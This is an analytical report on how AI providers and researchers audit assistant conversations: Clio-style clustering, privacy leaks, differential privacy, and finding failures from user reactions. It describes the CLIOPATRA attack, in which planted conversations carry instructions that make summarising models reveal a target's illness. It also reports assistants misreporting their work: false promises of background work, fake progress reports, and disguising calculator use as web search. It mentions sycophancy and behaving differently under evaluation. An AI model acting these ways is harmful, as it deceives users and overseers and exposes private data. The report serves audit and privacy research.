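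METR's question is easier to check against real outcomes. It had Claude estimate how long a task would have taken without AI and compared this with the time the person actually spent. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had applied a similar method to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, and estimated that they worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks. For the pilot, METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. A correlation can still hide a constant error, though. If Claude estimated twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and the estimated savings would be twice too large.

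### Why questions that worked on WildChat could fail on Claude

Anthropic's researchers revise their questions over several weeks as they see results from Claude conversations. Anthropic decided that outside groups could not do the same, because each new set of results it shared would have needed another privacy review. Testing on WildChat was the substitute.

A question can work well on WildChat but fail on Claude data, because WildChat has many casual and creative conversations, and most of them contain an answer to it. Suppose a researcher asks what mood the user wants to create. For somebody writing a ghost story, "suspense" is a good answer. For somebody fixing a spreadsheet, Claude may answer "calm and professional". A test on ten WildChat conversations might include several stories and no spreadsheets, so the question would seem to work. On Claude data, the same question could produce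 a large cluster of users who supposedly want a calm mood.

The mismatch was probably greatest for METR, since WildChat consists of chatbot conversations and METR was studying a coding agent that runs commands and edits files.

When the researchers applied the questions to the Claude data, they could see only the cluster descriptions and counts. Mistakes were hard to detect because a wrong description can sound reasonable. Shao and colleagues say they could not check their labels against the Claude conversations and expect some to be wrong.

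Anthropic removed one Oxford facet because its staff strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had led Clio to produce misleading cluster descriptions. They would have been less likely to catch a facet whose wrong answers looked plausible. A better safeguard would be for the few Anthropic employees authorised to read conversations to check a random sample of each facet's answers and publish the error rate. The outside researchers could then correct their results without seeing any conversations.

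### Similar tools

OpenAI's ChatGPT classifiers sort messages into categories chosen in advance. *SHIP* (2026) calls this approach structured extraction and contrasts it with clustering tools like Clio. Fixed categories suit an auditor who already knows what to count and wants to follow it over time, while clustering is better for finding things that nobody thought to look for. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, came across groups of people who wanted Claude to interpret their dreams or count the r's in "strawberry".

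*Urania* (2025) describes a tool that resembles Clio but adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published results. The tool groups conversations using differentially private clustering, then builds the cluster descriptions around keywords that several conversations share and adds random noise to the counts. This gives users a stronger guarantee than Clio's instructions to leave out private details. It also makes an unusual purpose even less likely to appear in the results, because a purpose that only one person states will not become a shared keyword.

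*CALLIOPE* (2026) presents a tool that does not use embeddings and compares it with the researchers' own versions of Clio and Urania, all running on Google's Gemini. Human raters judged the tools' output side by side on three collections of short texts. One of these, Banking77, contains questions from bank customers. Its labels are called "intents" but describe tasks such as reporting a lost card, so a tool that reproduced all of them would not have shown that it could tell an honest customer from a fraudster.

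Programmers have also written free versions of Clio. One of these, jxnl's *Kura*, summarises conversations, groups them with a faster form of k-means and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Its documentation advertises "Automatic Intent Discovery", described as finding "what users actually want (not what they say)". Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot reliably do this, and *Kura* uses essentially the same method. *Kura*'s sample output sorts 190 programming conversations under headings such as "React component development", which are topics and tasks that the users stated themselves.

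Phylliida (2025), in *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer*, released another version, which runs on a user's own computer. Phylliida used it with a small open model, Qwen 3 8B, to sort about 400,000 WildChat conversations and put the results online. Visitors can open a cluster, read its conversations and decide whether the description is fair.

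## Experiments: do the summaries protect the people in them?

Outside researchers who use Clio see only the descriptions and sizes of clusters, but a description could still identify somebody. If one mentioned a dentist in a small town who was hiding gambling debts from her business partner, her patients might well recognise her.

To back up a promise of privacy, a provider can add several protections and test whether private details get past them, as Anthropic did with Clio. Alternatively, it can build the tool so that it provably limits how much any one conversation can change the published results. Tamkin and colleagues chose testing for Clio because they found formal guarantees difficult to apply to free-text descriptions.

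### Anthropic's own test

Clio protects privacy through its instructions to Claude, its minimum cluster sizes and a final check by an AI judge. Tamkin and colleagues accept that any of these can fail, and that several could fail together. They count a detail as private if it could identify a person, a 15-person business or a village of 100 people.

Clio's developers tested its protections on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. An AI judge rated the original conversations, their summaries and the cluster descriptions on Clio's five-point privacy scale. A score of 3, the lowest acceptable, means that the text narrows down who someone could be to a few thousand people. About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

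That is a large improvement, but the final result probably comes from a small number of descriptions. Clio's published cost estimate is based on 100 conversations per cluster, and at that size 5,000 conversations would make only 50 clusters. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is consistent with a true leak rate as high as 6%.

The result also depends on the AI judge. Tamkin and colleagues tested the judge on 1,237 descriptions, after inserting fictional private details such as names, addresses and financial information into 630 of them. It classified 98% correctly. This is good evidence that the judge can spot a name or an address, but much weaker evidence that it would notice a combination of ordinary facts, such as an age and two symptoms, from which a relative would recognise the person.

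### Planting secrets in the data

Researchers can avoid relying on a judge by planting secrets in the conversations and searching the published text for them. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) wrote 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics and planted secrets in about 60% of them, including fake email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted secrets, 50 had a description that revealed at least one.

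Almost every description would have exposed somebody, but the risk to any one person was much lower, since only 51 of the 1,835 planted secrets (about one in 36) leaked.

Clio paraphrases conversations rather than quoting them, so these rates don't apply to it. But the rates are a good reason to avoid tools that illustrate clusters with users' own words.

Mehta then dropped every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to delete email addresses, phone numbers, postcodes and similar text from the remaining descriptions. No planted secrets got through, but this was close to inevitable because the software had patterns that matched them. Mehta notes that this kind of software would miss descriptive clues, such as a mention of a developer from a particular city who posted about a startup on a particular day. The experiment also applied both protections at once, so we can't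 tell how much each contributed.

### An attacker who adds conversations

Unlike these tests, *CLIOPATRA* involves an attacker who is trying to make the tool reveal information. Its three researchers, from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, wanted to know whether an outsider could learn a particular person's illness from Clio's published descriptions. One of them also helped develop Urania, a rival to Clio.

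The attacker opens accounts with the assistant and holds conversations like the one the target probably had, hoping Clio will cluster them together. The planted conversations also contain instructions meant to make the summarising models repeat the target's details in the cluster's description. The attacker plants one conversation fewer than the minimum cluster size, which exists to hide individuals. Clio will then publish the cluster only if someone else's conversation has joined it, so the attacker can infer from its publication that the trick has worked.

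The attacker must already know a good deal. In the main experiment, the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible illnesses. The attacker also knew which models the tool used and the minimum cluster size, though the researchers found that a rough estimate of the size was enough. A friend or colleague might know the personal details, and some people post them online.

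The researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using 1,000 WildChat conversations and 100 synthetic medical conversations as targets, one at a time. The attacker could decline to answer when no description matched the target. The results varied greatly with the models that ran the copy:

| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets for whom the attacker named an illness | Share of those answers that were correct |
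|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

A language model given only the target's age, gender and symptom would have been right in 16% to 24% of the same cases, so the descriptions gave the attacker a lot of new information. The widely quoted figure of 65% comes from Qwen, but Anthropic never designed Clio's prompts for Qwen. Claude's figure of 17% is a better guide to Clio itself.

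The attack also became less effective as the data grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack revealed the illness of 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The few answers it gave in the largest test were all correct.

The researchers left Clio's final check out of the main experiment, then ran it on 163 descriptions that had revealed a target's illness. It flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Its stated reasons were typically that the descriptions contained no names or places and that the symptoms were common. Anthropic's own test of the check was unlikely to reveal this weakness because that test used inserted names and addresses.

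Anthropic's staff also read the descriptions before releasing them to outsiders, and one that gives a person's age and illness should stand out. The researchers therefore made a version of the attack that disguises the illness as part of a harmless request. With Claude models, this version worked for 25% of targets, about as often as the open one. They judged the disguise by counting how many descriptions still mentioned an age, gender or symptom, which is weaker evidence than asking human reviewers to find the disguised descriptions.

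A successful attack of this kind would count as a failure by Anthropic's own standard, because the company's current list of privacy harms includes learning that a particular person has a serious medical condition. This is true even though Clio's instructions, which tell Claude to remove names, places and similar details, do not mention illnesses.

### Could anyone do this to Anthropic?

Before releasing the results of its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the cluster descriptions. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, and Anthropic offered them more credit if they needed it. According to Anthropic, they could not identify any user.

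They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description contained some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since the description identified no person or organisation, but it plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

The audit is good evidence that those particular descriptions are safe to publish. It does not contradict *CLIOPATRA*, because the auditors worked only from the published results, with no planted conversations to exploit.

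Anthropic separately considered whether an attacker could plant conversations, and judged this possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample, end up in the same cluster and pass both automated and human review.

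Sampling alone makes the attack much less likely to succeed. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to have about 49,000 planted conversations to get 49 into the sample. The target's conversation would also have a one in 1,000 chance of being sampled. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as in the largest test with Claude, the overall chance of success would be one in 50,000. An attacker willing to accept anyone's secret might do better, but the researchers have not tested an attack on many people at once.

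*CLIOPATRA* replies that outside access makes such an attack more likely, because a researcher who takes part in a study, or somebody that researcher talks to, could know its questions in advance. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the company hopes to expand the programme, which would give more people this kind of knowledge. *CLIOPATRA* also cites an Anthropic report from September 2026 as evidence that malicious groups already send the company very large numbers of conversations.

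To guard against malicious researchers, Anthropic has its own staff review, test and run every study. This would probably catch a suspicious question, but not a researcher who asks an ordinary question and has a friend plant the conversations. Timing the planted conversations may not be very hard either. METR's study had to include the release of a new Claude model, so anyone who knew the plan could have guessed roughly when to start planting them.

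Anthropic is probably right that this would be a very inefficient way to learn a particular person's secret today. But its argument depends on the attack being expensive and the attacker knowing little, and both could change. An audit would be more informative if the auditors could plant conversations about fictional people during a real study and then look for them in the results.

There is a similar dispute over Google's search records, which the European Commission wants Google to share with rival search engines. The Commission's rules allow a query through if, among other conditions, each name or word in it appears in the searches of at least 50 users. However, a query made up of common words can still be unique. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, studied six months of records prepared under these rules and identified people with simple methods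 that an attacker could automate. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), which examined data prepared under the same law, reports a re-identification rate of 0.094%, well below the 0.47% that its researchers had chosen to treat as insignificant. Both findings can be true, since a rate of about one in 1,000 would still leave many people identifiable in a country's searches, and the disagreement is largely about whether that is acceptable.

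### Differential privacy

Minimum sizes can fail to protect people even without an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. The tool hides the number showing high frustration because it is too small, but a reader can subtract to find that it is one.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results. It compares two datasets, x and x′, that are the same except that one contains an extra conversation. A tool M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results:

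Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

Suppose a published summary would have a 1% chance of mentioning a rare illness if a certain patient had never used the assistant. If ε is 0.1, including the patient's conversation can raise this chance to at most 1.1%, so a reader who sees the illness mentioned learns almost nothing about the patient. If ε is 1, the limit is 2.7%. If ε is 5, the limit is 148%, which is no limit for this result. An ε of 5 still gives some protection for an otherwise one-in-a-million result, because it can raise the chance to at most about one in 6,700.

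For a count, the usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact* (2023) gives the formula:

published count = true count + Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε

Here Δ is the most that one record can change the count, so it is 1 for a count of conversations. If ε is 1, the published count will be within 3 of the true one 95% of the time. If ε is 0.1, it will be within 30. The noise is the same size whether the true count is 12 or 40,000, so it can badly distort a small count while hardly affecting a large one.

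This limit holds whatever the other conversations contain, even if an attacker wrote all of them. It also covers anything someone later infers from the published results. But it weakens with each additional analysis of the same data, because the ε values add up.

### How Urania applies it, and what it loses

Urania, which Google researchers built, summarises and embeds each conversation much as Clio does. It then finds cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds noise, so that no single conversation can move a centre much. It assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, adds noise to each cluster's size and skips the clusters that seem too small.

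Next, a language model takes a sample of conversations from the cluster and chooses up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200, which the tool can also compile privately. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. A language model then writes the cluster's description from these keywords, without seeing any conversations. If the keyword "locksmith" is not on the list, no description can be based on it.

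*Urania* reports tests on the LMSYS collection. The researchers compared the tool's topics with those from a simplified version of Clio that had no formal protection. In this table, ε is the total for all the steps:

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics that Urania recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

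The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the four privacy settings to about 300 at the strongest, an ε of 5. That is still a weak guarantee, yet the tool had already lost more than nine-tenths of the topics. The researchers attribute much of this loss to the private clustering, which placed many centres where there were few or no conversations, so a better clustering method might lose fewer topics.

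The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge still preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This preference is poor evidence that Urania's descriptions are useful, since an AI judge also rated both tools' descriptions below 1.4 out of 5 on average. The researchers suspect that people would be more likely than an AI judge to notice the missing detail.

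The researchers' privacy test was also inconclusive, so the case for Urania rests on its proof. They ran each tool 200 times on small synthetic datasets, half of which included a sensitive medical conversation, and tried to tell from the output whether it was there. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.04, so the two tools may not have differed at all. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, nevertheless call the result evidence that Urania protects privacy significantly better.

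Knop and Liu also write that the proof makes it impossible for hidden instructions in a conversation to expose sensitive data. That claim is too strong unless ε is small. *CLIOPATRA* tested its attack on Urania, using the list of illnesses as Urania's keywords. At an ε of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the model, because the noise often put the wrong illness in the description. At an ε of 50, between 58% and 100% were correct. The paper used these very weak settings to allow a comparison with Clio, and says that real systems would seldom use them. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines to help organisations judge claims of this kind, and the first thing to ask a provider is the value of ε.

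Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation rather than a person, so for someone who discusses an illness in ten conversations, the combined limit is ten times ε.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system that gives each user a differential privacy guarantee with an ε of 1. The system analyses transcripts from the Recorder app on Pixel phones. A language model sorts them into categories inside secure hardware, where Google's staff cannot read them, and only a noisy count for each category leaves the hardware. The guarantee holds whatever question the developer asks, even one designed to single out a user. To get this guarantee, Google gives up free-text descriptions, so the system cannot report a problem that nobody has made a category for.

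### What the protections hide from an auditor

If a tool protects privacy by removing small groups, a size cutoff that removes a cluster of 12 people with an embarrassing illness also removes a cluster of 12 people who received dangerous advice, so auditors would miss the second cluster.

Suppose an assistant confuses two medicines with similar names and recommends a dangerous dose in one conversation out of 20,000. If it handles 100 million conversations a day, it makes this mistake 5,000 times daily. An outside auditor receives the clusters from a sample of 250,000 conversations. About 12 of those conversations contain the mistake, and the tool drops any cluster with fewer than 25 conversations, so the mistake would not appear as a cluster of its own.

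If the tool detects the mistake and groups all 12 conversations together, it will drop the cluster. If it doesn't, they may join a cluster of 2,000 conversations about medicines. Clio reads only 50 of that cluster's summaries, so the chance that it reads any of the 12 is about one in four. Even then, one summary in 50 is unlikely to affect the description. The auditor will probably read that people asked about doses and the assistant explained them.

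A larger sample can help, because the minimum is a fixed number of conversations:

| Minimum cluster size | Conversations needed to expect that many cases |
|---|---|
| 25 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 2 million |
| 1,000 | 20 million |

At Clio's 2024 prices, processing 2 million conversations would cost about $1,000, which a provider could easily afford. Screening the logs for conversations about medicines first, and clustering only those, would be better still. But this works only if the failures, though a small share of conversations, are common in absolute numbers. If an assistant has helped six people plan a murder, no sample will contain enough of those conversations to form a cluster of 25.

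Counting only the conversations that a tool drops can understate how many subjects it leaves out. In Mehta's experiment, the minimum cluster size of 25 removed 22 of the 54 clusters (41%), but those clusters held only about 7% of the planted secrets, and so probably about 7% of the conversations. A provider could truthfully say that its published results cover about 93% of use even though they leave out two-fifths of the subjects.

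Noise can be less of a problem than a minimum size if the auditor already knows what to look for. With an ε of 1, a count of 12 dangerous doses would usually come out between 9 and 15, which is accurate enough to raise the alarm. Finding the 12 is harder, because a classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 250 of the other conversations, and an auditor who cannot read any of them could not tell which flags were correct.

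Anthropic's plan to raise its minimums will make the planted-conversation attack harder. With a minimum of 500, an attacker would need 499 planted conversations in the sample, and Clio would read only 50 of the 500 summaries, so the target's would have a one-in-ten chance of being read. The higher minimums will also hide more failures from outside researchers.

Anthropic's enforcement staff do not face this limit because they can run Clio without the minimum sizes. They also skip the final privacy check and, according to Tamkin and colleagues, can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised people may see these results. They can investigate a cluster of six, but an outside auditor has to trust that they did. To check independently for rare and serious failures, an auditor would need to work inside the company under the same restrictions, with permission to read the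 conversations and publish the number of failures.

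## Observation: finding the assistant's failures in how users respond

An auditor who cannot tell what a user wanted can often see how the user responded to the answer. Users correct the assistant, rephrase the request, complain, give up, or stop an agent partway through a task. In a message such as "no, I meant the other column", the user supplies information about their intent that the original request left out.

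Researchers who study coding agents call such reactions pushback. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of these agents, defines pushback as correcting the agent's work, rejecting it, interrupting the agent before it finishes, or changing course because of what it did. The model that labels these messages must compare each one with the agent's latest actions rather than rely on tone alone. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions, counts corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken. In one of those sessions, an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even though the user corrected it several times.

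The two definitions conflict in a common case, when a user supplies a detail that the agent had no way of knowing. This can count as a correction under the *SWE-chat* definition but as ordinary conversation under the other. Whether the agent failed depends on whether it should have asked for the detail, so two auditors could report quite different failure rates for the same sessions.

Agent logs make complaints easier to check. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 sessions in which the developer's messages appear alongside the agent's file edits and commands. If a developer complains that the agent broke a file, an auditor can look at the edit. All these sessions were public, though, so developers who keep their work private are missing.

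### OpenAI's search for conversations that turn sour

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used users' reactions to look for failures in ChatGPT. AI judges read past conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and picked out those in which the user's mood got worse. The judges then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and quoted their evidence. Models then grouped the problems by theme. OpenAI ran this process on millions of conversations in several languages.

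Conversations whose mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Worsening mood can therefore help an auditor choose which conversations to read, but it is a poor way to count failures. Sheahan does not report the underlying rates, but suppose that mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that 2% of these and 1% of the others violate the Model Spec. In 100,000 conversations, there would be 200 violations among those whose mood worsened and 900 among the rest. An auditor who read only the first group would miss more than four-fifths of the violations.

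Part of the doubling may also come from the judges. An angry complaint strongly suggests that something went wrong, so a judge that sees one may be more likely to find a violation. OpenAI could test this by hiding the user's later messages from the judge that checks for violations.

In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete data under certain conditions. The request was unclear about whether to delete entire rows or only cells in particular columns. ChatGPT assumed entire rows and supplied the code without asking or suggesting a backup. The user ran it, then wrote back, surprised and annoyed, that it had deleted all their data. Sheahan classes this as a minor violation of the Model Spec, under which models should state their assumptions and ask questions when appropriate.

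The same macro would have suited a user who wanted to delete rows, so deleting them was a purpose-dependent failure, and the auditor knows about it only because the user wrote back. The reply also recorded a harm that would normally stay outside the log. If the user had closed the window without replying, the conversation would have looked like a completed task.

Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work on something in the background, which it could not do, and had given delivery times. When the frustrated user asked where the work was, ChatGPT contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it could not do the job. The judge inferred from the contradiction that the promises had been false.

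A false delivery time is no use to anyone, so it is a failure whatever the user's purpose. Once auditors know about this failure, they can search the logs for every promise of a delivery time, including those made to users who never came back to complain. OpenAI's later tests include "promising background tasks" as a separate category.

Sheahan also compared judges on a test set that combined production conversations with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The judges rated each problem's severity from 0 to 7, and human experts supplied the reference ratings. GPT-5's ratings came closest to the experts', followed by those of o3 and then o1, two older OpenAI models. The models ranked in the same order on F1, mostly because the better judges found more of the problems. Letting a judge reason for longer also helped, but less. Sheahan concludes that o1, then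 about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of audit.

The ranking is believable, but the scores are a poor guide to accuracy in production, because the test set contained far more misbehaviour than ordinary traffic does. When failures are rare, most of the flags from even a good judge can be wrong.

OpenAI also checked whether the method could detect known differences between its models. The judges found, for example, that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o, a change users had already complained about on social media. This is good evidence that the method picks up problems many users notice, but weaker evidence for Sheahan's more ambitious claim that judges can find failures users missed.

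### Feedback in public conversations

Outside researchers can study users' reactions in WildChat and the LMSYS collection. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The six labels were praise, four kinds of negative feedback (rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, explaining how to fix it, and asking for something that was missing), and no feedback. Two of the researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.60 on the six labels and 0.74 on the simpler choice of positive, negative or none. The two people who judged whether WildChat users had completed their tasks reached a kappa of only 0.25, so annotators find it much easier to recognise a complaint than a success.

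Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback automatically. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Newer models would probably do better.

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. In 34 WildChat conversations, Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of the second messages. *WildReward* (2026) classifies 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection as 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. Liu's sample was tiny, but the difference in definitions probably matters more. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, although the user may never have asked for labels and the first plot may have been good. The message shows what the user wants now, but it doesn't prove that the assistant failed.

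Praise is rarer and can be misleading. Liu and colleagues read the LMSYS requests that had led to praise and found many attempts to get round the model's restrictions, with users encouraging it to carry on. An auditor who took praise as a sign of good behaviour would therefore credit the assistant for some of its worst replies.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints can help improve a model. GPT-4o-mini rewrote replies that had drawn complaints, using either the complaint or the original request alone, and the researchers trained two small models on each set of rewrites. With the WildChat data, one model scored 6.32 on a benchmark of short questions when trained on rewrites that used the complaint, and 5.77 when trained on rewrites that ignored it. On a benchmark of longer and more complex requests, it scored 31.8 with the complaint-based rewrites and 51.7 with the others. The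 researchers suggest that these longer requests were already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow plain instructions less closely. Feedback can therefore help show what one user wanted and still be a noisy signal for training.

### Complaints without a failure

In the 2026 pilot with Claude data, Shao and colleagues at Stanford found some form of friction in 49.7% of conversations, and users tried to recover from it in 78.7% of those. Friction includes misunderstandings on both sides as well as the model's errors. It often led the user to clarify, refine or learn something. This productive friction was concentrated in demanding work such as drafting legal documents, debugging software and developing a brand. Somebody drafting a contract may reject three versions of a clause before working out what it should cover. Counting each rejection as a failure would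 give low scores to some of Claude's most useful conversations.

Clustering tools tend to report a problem in every conversation when a question requires one, but half of these conversations were labeled free of friction, so the question evidently allowed that answer. The label "productive" is less well supported, because Claude judged it from the conversation without knowing whether the contract held up or whether the user thought the argument had been worth the time.

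In the Oxford group's early results, as Anthropic summarises them, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations within conversations. A refusal may provoke pushback, but a user who insists on a false claim may also provoke disagreement. Claude also labelled both sides of each conversation, so it may have inferred some of the users' annoyance from the refusals.

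Even if refusals cause pushback, many are correct. *WildReward* notes cases where a model rightly refused a sensitive request and the user complained anyway. A stalker who asks how to read his former girlfriend's messages may object if the assistant refuses and thank it if it explains. Ranking the two replies by his reactions would then put the harmful one first. Users themselves do not always equate annoyance with failure. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) agreed somewhat more that refusals are frustrating (an average rating of 3.35) than that they are a sign of failure (2.99).

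However, refusals explain few of the complaints in public logs. Liu and colleagues found refusals in about 2.5% of LMSYS replies and under 1% of WildChat replies, and they were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

A user's mood can also worsen for reasons unrelated to the assistant. In one of Sheahan's cases, the user wanted help rewriting messages that begged another person for a gift card. The judge mistook the distress in those messages for the user's own reaction and flagged the conversation. On closer reading, the judge identified a possible romance scam that ChatGPT had helped to write. Sheahan rightly calls this "a fortunate catch", since the judge had flagged the conversation for the wrong reason. In other conversations the user is upset about a divorce or an exam, and a judge asked to explain the change in mood may attribute it to whatever the assistant said last.

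Sometimes the next message comes from a different person. Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimate in *A paradox of AI fluency* that more than 200,000 conversations in the larger WildChat release belong to an automated agent in a game's group chat. Successive messages there seem to come from different players, so an insult may be aimed at another player rather than the model's answer.

### Failures without a complaint

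Users may not visibly react to most failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI annotators look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations, leaving out immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit requests. The annotators reported a failure in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the user did, and 9% were mixed.

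The most common patterns were users who left abruptly, replies that missed the user's goal without either side noticing, and wrong answers that the model gave confidently and the user accepted. An auditor can confirm a wrong answer by looking it up. The other two patterns are much more doubtful as signs of failure, because satisfied users also leave without comment, and an annotator has to guess an unstated goal to judge that a reply missed it.

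The annotators' high agreement does not settle this. When the two annotator models judged the conversations directly, kappa was 0.62. Potts and Sudhof then had three models list signals in each conversation, such as a user expressing frustration, and gave the annotators only a short report of those signals. Kappa rose to 0.84, but fell to 0.77 when the annotators also saw the conversation. Potts and Sudhof chose the method with the highest agreement. But two annotators given the same report will agree more often, and any mistake in the report will lead both to err.

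The 79% figure is also partly due to how short the conversations are. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain in the log. In longer conversations, 50% of the failures the annotators found were still invisible, so an auditor who relied on complaints would miss them.

The failures that users react to come disproportionately from skilled users' conversations. In their study of fluency, Potts and Sudhof had a model rate how skilfully people used the assistant in about 27,000 WildChat conversations, then left out two large groups of unusual ones. Annotators found failures in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. Of those failures, 59% were visible for the most skilled users and 12% for the least skilled, or about 38 and 3 visible failures per 100 conversations. Auditors who follow complaints will therefore mostly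 find problems that affect experts, who are better able to look after themselves.

Some of this gap comes from the measure itself, because the model counted refining and questioning the assistant's answers as signs of skill, so users who never object will rarely be rated highly. A survey of users' experience, or a test of their skill outside the conversation, would separate skill from the tendency to object.

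Bad answers are hardest to catch when they please users, because every signal those users give is positive. In a study of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic looked for ones that might weaken people's judgement or independence. According to Illingworth (2026), in *The AI You Like Most Is the One Taking Over Your Decisions*, users approved of these conversations most. Since thumbs-up ratings can mislead in this way, auditors have to look for flattery directly, as Anthropic did when it measured how often Claude was sycophantic towards people who wanted personal advice. It found half as much sycophancy in relationship advice from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6.

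A user who raises no objection in the log may still not have accepted the answer. Only 11 of the 24 behaviours that Anthropic lists as typical of skilled AI users can be observed in a conversation. The rest, such as thinking about the consequences before sharing what the AI wrote, happen elsewhere. A user might spot an invented source in an essay, delete it and never tell the assistant.

### Replaying requests to a new model

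An auditor can judge the answers directly instead of relying on users' reactions. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has it answer requests from the company's logs and judges the answers. OpenAI introduced this method in December 2025 as "production evaluations" and described a larger version in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details. Software removes identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers then draw user messages from them at random. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds, such as lying about tools. After the release,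 the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the forecast was.

A model might behave better than usual if it classifies a request as a test. Real requests have the advantage that this seldom happens. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional tests.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they had updated the software after the model's release. The forecasts were more accurate than ones based on prompts known to cause trouble (p = 0.047), but not more accurate overall than assuming that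 every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). Replay did better on the larger changes, which matter most. Its forecast was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one. Their audit did find calculator hacking when they replayed conversations to the earlier GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have caught it before releasing that model. This is a success, but it is a single case, in hindsight, of a fairly common behaviour. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than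 one message in 200,000.

Agents are harder to replay because their commands change things. Rerunning an old request to clean up a database could delete a live one. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, OpenAI had another model imitate the results of each command. Giving that model access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and similar past results made the imitations realistic enough that an AI judge picked them over the real sessions 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance.

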